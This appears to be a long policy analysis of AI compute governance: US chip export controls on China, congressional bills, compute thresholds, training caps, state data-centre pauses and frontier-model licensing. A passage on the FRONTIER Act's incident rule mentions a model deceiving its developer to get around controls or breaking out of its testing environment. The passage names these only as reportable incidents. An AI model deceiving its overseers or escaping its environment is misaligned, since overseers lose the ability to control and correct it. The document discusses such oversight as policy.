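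Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain companies headquartered in the US. They also need licences for exports to the United Arab Emirates, unless only preapproved companies are involved. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The repeal also removes AI model weights from BIS's list of controlled technologies.

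BIS took 18 months to replace the Diffusion Rule after announcing it would. The new rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, so almost all the lead time was spent deciding on the rule and drafting it.

The rule could be vulnerable in court because it conflicts with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale also points out that BIS itself pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. But the rule's legal basis is firmer than the June order's, at least for new shipments, because BIS plainly has the power to control exports of physical chips. It is more doubtful that a rule of October 2023 already covered chips exported so that Chinese companies could be their main remote users, as BIS now maintains. BIS advises companies that read that rule more narrowly to report their own violations.

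### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese buyers. Under a rule published the next month, BIS could approve sales of the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X case by case, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent tester in the United States had checked the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

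Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* covers the licensing records that a House committee released in November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved nearly 880,000. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. Tencent got all 150,000 it wanted, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military a year earlier. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also reports approvals of 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

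The approved chips would have provided more than 1,000 times the computing power at which the November rule begins to restrict a foreign data centre. This policy seems inconsistent. The government had a financial reason, unrelated to security, to treat sales and rentals differently, because it takes a share of the sales.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese buyers than the US had approved. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a July hearing that shipments had begun, according to Legis1, a news service covering Congress. By then the Chinese government was also restricting the chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s in August, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). Most of the chips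 the US had allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

In the three months to October, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, and sales in the previous quarter were lower. Nvidia has since stopped shipping even the H200s it has licences for. After BIS granted the licences, Beijing's import rules and then Nvidia's decision to stop shipping limited sales more than the US controls did.

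### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon take away much of this discretion. Eastland, who covers chip policy for Bloomberg, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The package had not yet passed.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit which AI chips the executive branch can license for sale to China. The text proposed in June by Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, divides data-centre chips into two groups (Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The weaker group includes chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, such as the H200. Commerce would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before licensing such a chip for China, and certify that the sale would not harm national security or help China's military. Congress could then block the sale by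 joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution, so the notice requirement would mainly slow sales and make them easier to criticise.

Commerce would have to refuse every licence for the stronger group, chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which includes Blackwell chips. The group also includes chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800, so Nvidia couldn't avoid the ban by designing a new chip for China that falls just short of 21,000.

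Mast's text would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after Commerce sent Congress a national AI strategy. It set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could prolong the freeze by delaying submission.

Eastland reports that the later version's ban on the strongest chips would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. An 18-month ban starting in January 2027 would end in July 2028, after the AI Futures Project's latest date for a superhuman AI researcher but long before the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which could give the November rule a clearer legal basis.

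The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, US officials would first negotiate with allies over tighter controls on companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and then impose US controls on those companies. An earlier draft would have banned the companies from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current version would require them to get US permission. This is a significant concession, because a ban on new machines stops Chinese factories from expanding, while a ban on servicing could also reduce their current output.

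### Checking where a chip is

One way to check a chip's location is to measure signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

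A server in Singapore could use this to check that a chip supposedly in Malaysia has not gone to China, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The check is much harder in Taiwan. A server in Taipei would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out the Chinese coast, and ordinary network equipment might add enough delay to make a chip that is actually in Taiwan fail.

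The measurement only gives a maximum distance. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or a congested cable, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a breach. A fast reply is better evidence, but someone who extracted the secret key could answer from another machine, and a direct radio link is faster than fibre and could stretch the 1,000 km maximum to about 1,500 km. The check also covers only the moment when it takes place. If a chip is offline, the check shows only that it didn't answer.

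Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or what they are computing. Chips in a Malaysian data centre could pass every test while a Chinese company rents them all. Location checks can therefore help against smuggling, but against rentals officials need customer records of the kind that the November rule requires. (Checks on the computation itself raise separate problems.)

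Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that Nvidia will now require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This weakens the argument that the Chip Security Act's requirements are infeasible. A software requirement could also apply to chips that are already installed, while a new hardware feature could only be added to the next generation.

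### How long a ban takes to bite

A ban on chip sales can take legal effect in a day, but the chips a country already has keep running. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and imports enough to double its stock every year. The middle column shows a complete ban with no replacements. In the last column, the country's own factories replace 30,000 of the lost imports each year.

| Time since the ban | Stock if imports had continued | Stock under a complete ban | Stock under a ban, with home-made chips |
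|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| One year | 200,000 | 100,000 (half) | 130,000 (65%) |
| Two years | 400,000 | 100,000 (a quarter) | 160,000 (40%) |

In this example the ban takes away only growth in the country's chip supply, not existing chips, so its effect starts small and compounds. The country could also delay the effect on its best model. If its leading developer used 20,000 chips for its last training run, the government could take another 20,000 from other companies so that the developer could still double the size of its next run. Other research and commercial services would suffer first.

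For someone who expects dangerous systems in 2027, a ban on chip sales that begins that January would do fairly little by the end of the year. Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to work because they limit the factories that will make later chips. Limits on rented computing can work fastest. Unlike a sales ban, they can take away chips a customer is already using, because the data centre can end the contract.

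### Whether the controls have worked

Some restricted chips have reached China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks's account in The Business Times, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted there. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. It is unclear from his admission how many chips were diverted.

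The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, describe how Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. About a year later, on 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian companies to the Entity List, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

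A year is a long time if AI timelines are short, and an Entity List entry only restricts future shipments. In July, while defending a request for a $215 million budget increase, Kessler described his enforcement unit as overburdened, according to Legis1. Smuggling is already illegal, so more inspectors would probably do more to reduce it than another statute.

The licence applications suggest that the controls caused a chip shortage in China, even though smuggling and rentals got around them. Nvidia and AMD probably would not have asked to export 3.4 million older chips if their Chinese customers could get enough good ones at home. Those customers may have ordered more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut the numbers, so the applications are better evidence that a shortage existed than of its size.

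Comparisons of AI models are harder to interpret. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. That estimate is almost a year old, and it doesn't measure how large the gap would have been without controls. American companies have also spent more on data centres, and Chinese developers can narrow the gap through distillation, which needs far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. A Chinese company could come close on a benchmark and still lack the chips to serve many customers or run many experiments.

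The shortage should matter more once AI systems do much of the research. A company's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run at once, so a country with a quarter of the compute could run roughly a quarter as many copies of the same model. This seems the best reason for someone with short timelines to favour controls. The same mechanism would also help the leading American developers pull ahead, and a lead of seven months or more makes the world safer only if they or their government use some of it to slow down.

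### Huawei, and the prospects of an agreement

Huang's main objection is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its largest Chinese rival, Huawei, a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records similar concerns that controls encourage Chinese self-reliance. It also notes that China already pursues self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to its market as domestic ones improve.

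The H200 case supports that reply. James reports that Washington allowed sales to China, but Beijing let in only a few of the chips while Chinese-made chips took over the market. Huawei would probably have had much of its protected market whatever the United States did. Still, earlier US bans may be part of why Beijing is so determined not to depend on American suppliers, and a new ban would remove any doubt it still has.

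This objection matters little if the critical period is 2027 or 2028, because Huawei can't quickly replace the best foreign chips without the best chipmaking machines and enough advanced memory. But if AGI comes in 2040 or 2050, the ban may have helped create a second supply chain that the US and its allies can't restrict. Controls on chipmaking machines delay that outcome better than controls on chips do, and they don't deprive Nvidia of the chip sales that fund its research.

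A ban could also make it harder to reach an agreement with China on AI. The Business Times predicts that Beijing will see the new bills as escalation. A government that believes its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind has little reason to accept limits on its own AI, or to admit inspectors who might learn where its chips are. Supporters can answer that China might accept inspections in return for better chips. But that works only if somebody in Washington can lift the restrictions, and a permanent statutory ban would stop a president from doing so, whether as a favour to Nvidia or in exchange for a verified limit on dangerous AI development. Congress could solve this by allowing, with its approval, a presidential suspension of the ban only under an agreement that includes inspections.

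## Limits on computing power at home

Chip export controls don't limit how much compute American developers can buy and use, so anyone worried about what those developers will build needs measures that apply at home. Many of the proposed measures fall under compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI through the computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of that idea.

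People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Officials can detect a large data centre from the power it uses, keep chips from a particular user, measure how much computing someone does, and watch the few companies that make the chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could therefore use compute to see who is developing which AI systems, direct resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules.

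The 19 authors, some of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which measures would be desirable. They warned that carelessly designed measures could invade privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power, and they wanted to exempt small-scale computing. They also quoted an objection from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argued that nuclear weapons required physical objects that inspectors could count, while advances in AI happen in people's minds. This is true of algorithms but less convincing for frontier models, which still take tens of thousands of chips to train, though better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given ability.

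### Reporting large training runs

The lightest measure requires developers to tell the government about training runs above a set size. President Biden's 2023 executive order put such a requirement into effect within about three months, and Congress could make one harder to revoke by passing it as law. Beforehand, the agency needs only a definition of what to count, a secure way to receive the reports, and staff who can interpret them.

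The companies supply their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every run. Officials can still check the figures roughly with arithmetic. A chip of the H100's generation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in training, so 100,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^19 per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If a company reports a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month when it had 100,000 chips available, an inspector should ask what the other 90% of that capacity was used for.

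Sastry and colleagues suggest that reports should come from cloud companies, which rent out chips, as well as from developers. An agency could then compare the two reports on the same training run. This doesn't work for a developer that owns its data centres, because no second company could report the run.

If a training run takes a month, a quarterly report may arrive after the company has trained the model and started using it internally. Requiring companies to report before training starts gives officials time to use another legal power.

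### Identity checks on cloud customers

A government could also require cloud companies to find out who their large customers are and what they are training. Banks already run similar "know your customer" checks to prevent money laundering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of controls on AI models in use, traces the proposal for American cloud companies to Egan and Heim. Heim and colleagues extended it, arguing that cloud companies could also keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce the rules.

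The United States moved slowly when it tried to require identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write the rule in January 2021. The department took three years to publish a proposal and had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. Before the checks can work, the government has to decide which customers count as large, and the cloud companies have to collect documents and find out who owns each customer. The companies already have billing records, so a rule limited to the biggest customers could take months if officials treated it as urgent.

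These checks are better at finding hidden customers than at restraining well-known developers such as Google, Meta and xAI, which train models in their own data centres. A smaller developer could split its work among several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it. Someone would have to combine the companies' records to detect this.

Ansari adds that the checks become harder when customers run models instead of training them. Customers who train models are usually large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, while those who run them send huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. Monitoring those requests also intrudes much more on people's privacy than asking who rented 10,000 chips for a month.

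### Duties above a compute threshold

A compute threshold can trigger duties beyond reporting, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or securing its weights. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's reporting order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as does California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. A legislature normally has to create such duties, and officials then have to decide what counts as an adequate test. In the EU, the first duties for developers of general-purpose models applied a year after the Act entered into force.

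The main attraction of a threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether the duty will apply. Training takes about six FLOP for each active parameter and each token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's active parameters are, in effect, the weights it uses for a given token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 5% more text would take the total over 10^26. A developer can therefore avoid a duty that applies at 10^26 FLOP by stopping training slightly early, with almost no loss in the model's ability.

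Algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold less useful over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 a year. The table applies factors of 3, 10 and 60 to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Time from now | Needs fall 3-fold a year | Needs fall 10-fold a year | Needs fall 60-fold a year |
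|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

In two years, at the slowest rate, a developer would still need 10,000 chips for about a month to reproduce today's ability, and officials could find a cluster of that size. At the fastest rate, 16 chips could do it in 50 days. Those chips would fit in two ordinary servers, and no government could monitor every pair of servers. Nobody knows which rate will hold, and AI systems that do research could push it higher.

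Over time, a fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP today and the trend continues, one will take 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. By then, a regulator with a 10^26 threshold could be reading reports on many unremarkable models while missing a small, efficient one with the capabilities that prompted the rule. One remedy is to let officials change the threshold without a new statute. The European Commission can do this, and it can also designate a model below the threshold.

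The six-FLOP formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks. Producing each token of an attempt takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the 400-billion-parameter model learned from 10 trillion tokens of its own attempts, this would add 8 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 1.28 × 10^26, well over the threshold, while the first stage alone is just under it. A law therefore has to specify whether later training counts, as California's does.

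The EU, US and UK threshold regimes that Ansari compares put no duties on inference, the running of a finished model. Yet a model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's illustration, a developer might use 10^24 FLOP of training and heavy inference to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. Running one copy of a model also takes only a few chips, according to Barnett, compared with 10,000 or 100,000 for training.

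This gap is especially serious for people who expect short timelines. A company could set thousands of copies of a finished model to work on AI research, and a training threshold would not apply again until the company trained a large successor. A duty could instead depend on how many chips a company controls, measured by their total compute, regardless of how it uses them. Barnett points out that if dangerous uses of inference need a great deal of compute, they may only be feasible on large clusters that officials already monitor.

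Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. A law based on total FLOP covers this, but inspectors who look only for large clusters may miss it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A skilled developer might disguise the transfers, and with a lower size limit, inspectors would have far more places to check.

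Critics and defenders of thresholds disagree less than they seem to. In Ansari's summary, Sara Hooker calls thresholds shortsighted because the link between training compute and risk is unstable. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways to get around them, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one. Erben and colleagues defend the EU's threshold and propose a method for updating it, but they cover only training. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful as a first screen but not enough to regulate AI on their own. That seems right, and a first screen is worth having quickly because it gives officials a short list of models to examine by other means.

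### A cap on training runs

A cap forbids training above a set size, however careful the developer is. The proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) set caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, or from a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order to ten times that threshold. Some of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. Under the stricter of two such limits, 10^19 useful FLOP per second, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, so the speed limit would restrict developers long before a cap of that size did.

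In the United States, a cap would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The closest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The new Congress may be more receptive, but the same president can still veto what it passes.

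Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Barnett says a lasting cap would require governments to gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, and check that nobody was using the hardware for banned training. Barnett also thinks they would have to restrict some AI research for the restraint to last more than a few months. None of this exists yet at the necessary scale. A first domestic cap could start with less, since only a few well-known companies can train at 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors with access to those companies' records could catch most breaches for a while.

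The value of a cap depends on how much progress comes from larger training runs. At the historical rate, training compute doubles four times in two years, which a cap at today's level would prevent. Better algorithms would still add the equivalent of about three doublings over that time at the slowest rate Barnett cites, so the cap would remove more than half the growth. At the fastest rate they would add about twelve, so the cap would remove only a quarter, and its main effect would be to make developers look harder for efficient methods. This calculation leaves out the compute used in experiments that produce better algorithms. A limit on a company's total compute would restrict those experiments too, so it could slow progress more than a cap on single runs.

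Another approach is to cap the number of AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues call this a crude quota and say it would raise prices for everyone, hurt those who already struggle to afford compute, and discourage investment in factories that take years to build. Chipmakers that lost profits would keep lobbying against it. A quota alone also wouldn't let the government choose who gets the chips, and the leading AI companies can pay the most for them. A government could instead buy most or all of the best chips at market prices to create a "compute reserve", but few legislatures would approve the money quickly.

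The strongest objection to a national cap is that it doesn't bind anyone abroad. If American developers are a few months ahead, a cap of a few months might do them little harm, but a longer one would let foreign rivals catch up unless those rivals accepted similar limits. A lasting cap therefore depends on an international agreement.

### Pauses on data centres in 2026

Limits on land, permits and electricity are the bluntest option because they affect everything a data centre does, from storing company records to training frontier models. They are also the limits on compute that American states and towns adopted in 2026, mostly because people objected to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise rather than to dangerous AI.

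| State | What officials paused | Scope | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Discretionary permits, from 14 July | 50 megawatts (MW) or more | In force, with no end date in the order |
| Texas | Approvals to switch on new sites, from 3 August | 75 MW or more | No public sign that the pause has ended |
| Texas | Environmental permits, from 21 September | Data centres under audit | Ended in mid-November |
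| Oregon | Air and water permits, from 9 October | New or expanding data centres | In force until July 2027 |

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas started the grid pause by ordering an audit of data centres that wanted a connection. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, halted approvals the same day. It also stopped its first group study of large power users, part of the process for connecting them. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, and state commissioners were to discuss the findings a week later.

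The grid pause left two large gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says it probably doesn't cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle. It probably also leaves out sites that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT's grid. Within two days, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), written by lawyers, advised developers in a hurry to consider power that needed no ERCOT connection.

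New York's order took effect as soon as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. Her office expects the pause to last up to a year, but the order sets no time limit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Developers can continue if the state had already deemed their permit applications complete, Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) reported. Maine's legislature had passed a stricter moratorium in the spring, for data centers of 20 MW or more, but the governor vetoed it.

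Oregon shows how much a governor can do with ordinary permits. In September Governor Tina Kotek paused data centres on state land, but her office said the state lacked authority for a statewide moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). A month later she sent environmental regulators a letter telling them to stop issuing air and water permits for data centres. Most large data centres can't be built without these permits, so the effect was much the same as a statewide moratorium (KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026)). Amazon complained that she had acted abruptly and without consulting the businesses affected.

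On 3 November, communities in ten states also voted on 41 data-centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many were narrower than a ban. Some capped size, typically at 25 MW, and others imposed pauses of around 180 days. At least six localities voted to ban construction, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), although its headline says that all ten states voted for bans. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it.

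Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If the estimate is even roughly right, the industry gained little from its spending in these votes.

More pauses are likely. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that 35% of the governors elected in November supported bans or moratoria. In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects on her first day, and legislators are considering a moratorium of perhaps 18 months (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa of Texas can probably extend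 her state's pause on her own, but she needs the legislature, including a Republican Senate, to end the industry's tax breaks (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026).

### Slower training, or training somewhere else

A new data centre usually takes one to three years to build, and longer if it has to wait for power lines or generating equipment. The fastest projects take much less time. xAI says it fitted out an existing factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024. Refusing a permit in late 2026 would therefore mostly reduce the compute available in 2028 or later. It would do almost nothing to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because developers would use sites they had already built or started.

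Texas's grid pause can take effect sooner because it applies to the last step, when a finished building receives power. For someone who expects a crisis within a year, control over that step is more useful than control over planning permission. But the number of projects in the queue exaggerates the pause's effect, because many of them would never have opened anyway. ERCOT had more than 1,800 requests for over 474 gigawatts, five times its grid's record demand, and in September it placed only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier.

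The size limits cover the largest training sites. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, then 100,000 chips need 140 MW, well above the limits in New York and Texas. But a site within a 25 MW cap could still hold about 18,000 H100-generation chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over five months, and newer chips would be faster. Local caps could slow frontier training and spread it across more sites without stopping it.

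Developers can also go elsewhere. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. In Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*, the chief executive of a climate-risk company predicts that data centres will move to states with looser rules, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warns that some could go overseas. Both predictions are plausible when one state pauses construction, but become less so as more places refuse data centres. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

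Local opposition had disrupted many data center projects before the statewide pauses. Between March and June 2025, opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine, worth $98 billion in total, according to a Data Center Watch count reported in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The total rose partly because companies were proposing so many projects, and it doesn't show how much frontier training anyone lost.

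If pauses make computing capacity scarce, frontier training may be one of the last activities affected. The leading AI companies can outbid most other customers or move their own chips from serving users to research. National Law Review reports that working data centres are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to build, which favours companies that already have them. Smaller firms, universities and safety researchers who rent compute could lose access first. A moratorium that exempted small projects and research centres would reduce this harm, but the leading companies would still have their existing sites.

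Officials could also attach conditions to these permits. Texas already requires developers in its audit to disclose who owns and controls each project, how much power it will use and where the power will come from. A state could use such disclosures to build a register of large AI sites, which a federal agency would need before it could enforce a cap. Conditions on how a company trains its models would be harder to defend in court, because the permits exist to protect the grid, air and water.

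## Licences for the most capable models

Unlike a cap, licensing lets a developer train a model of any size once it has persuaded an official that the model will be safe enough. No US law requires such a licence, nor would the main bills before Congress. These bills rely on published plans, audits and incident reports, and some would let an official stop a model in an emergency.

Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that reporting duties alone were not enough. They complained that officials had more oversight of a new apartment building than of a frontier model. Aviation regulators approve a new aeroplane before it flies, and Anderljung and Korinek wanted officials to have a similar power over the release of frontier models and possibly over their development.

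### What the law has to settle

A legislature has to choose whether to require a licence for training, internal use or release. Release is the easiest to define and to police, but a release licence misses models that a company keeps to itself. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill's definition covered only models accessible to users in the United States, so a developer might have argued that it excluded a model reserved for the developer's own staff.

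A training licence applies earliest, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A licence for internal use best addresses the fear of recursive self-improvement, but it needs careful wording because the company must run the model in tests to produce the evidence it submits. The law could allow testing in an isolated environment and require a licence before the model does any of the company's real work.

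The applicant then has to meet a standard. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggest a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The company has to prove its case, and the examiner looks for flaws in it. Anderljung and Korinek reject a rule under which a regulator could refuse only models it had proved unsafe, because the companies have far more expertise than the regulator.

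The law also needs a deadline for the examiner's decision and a rule for what happens if the examiner misses it. An understaffed regulator will approve nearly everything if a missed deadline counts as approval, but can halt the industry just by being slow if it counts as refusal. Companies and officials already fight over the length of even voluntary early access. The June 2026 executive order set it at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

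Inspectors have to check that the company keeps to the conditions of its licence, and the regulator needs the power to suspend the licence, because tests don't find everything a model can do. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it reasoned when asked to think step by step.

Suppose a country has such a system, and a developer wants to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips.

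| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 January | The developer applies to train Heron. It submits its security plan, the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop. |
| 2 February | The regulator approves training, on the last day of a 30-day limit. Training starts on 7 February. |
| 20 March | Heron scores above an agreed limit on a hacking test. The developer pauses training and inspectors visit. |
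| 29 March | Training resumes after the developer tightens access to the weights. |
| 13 May | Training ends. The developer tests Heron in isolation for two weeks. |
| 27 May | The developer submits a safety case for internal use. |
| 11 July | After 45 days, the regulator allows ordinary office work and programming but not research on Heron's successor. |
| 25 July | The developer applies to release Heron. |
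| 23 September | After 60 days, the regulator approves release with filters on questions about weapons and hacking. |
| 13 October | The regulator suspends public access, a day after an outsider gets past the filters. It lifts the suspension on 2 November, after a retest. |

Heron reaches the public 133 days after training ends. The regulator accounts for 105 of those days and the developer's own tests for the other 28. The condition of 11 July may matter most to someone with short timelines, because it stops Heron from speeding up AI research while people still know little about the model.

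### Plans, audits and incident reports

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have let Heron's developer skip all three approvals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. Its only licences are for the outside organisations that check developers. The bill's duties increase with the size of the company.

| Developer | Test, with money counted over three years | Main duties |
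|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
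| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass the audit. Both the auditor and the verifier would have a legal right of access to the company's records, staff and systems.

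Registration resembles a licence in that a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers only its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI. The penalty for breaking the reporting and audit rules is up to $1 million a day for each violation.

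The incident rule is stronger. A developer would have to report if someone stole a model's weights, if it lost control of a model, or if a model deceived it to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. It would have to report these incidents even if no one was hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, interprets loss of control to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment. Officials would then hear about near misses, which are the best warning they are likely to get.

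But the table has a gap. A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest group, where it would not need a framework, an auditor or regular reports on internal use. This is the kind of company one would expect to pursue recursive self-improvement in private. Anthropic has shared a rival draft with members of Congress. The framework behind it would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Replacing "and" with "or" between the FRONTIER Act's two tests would close most of the gap.

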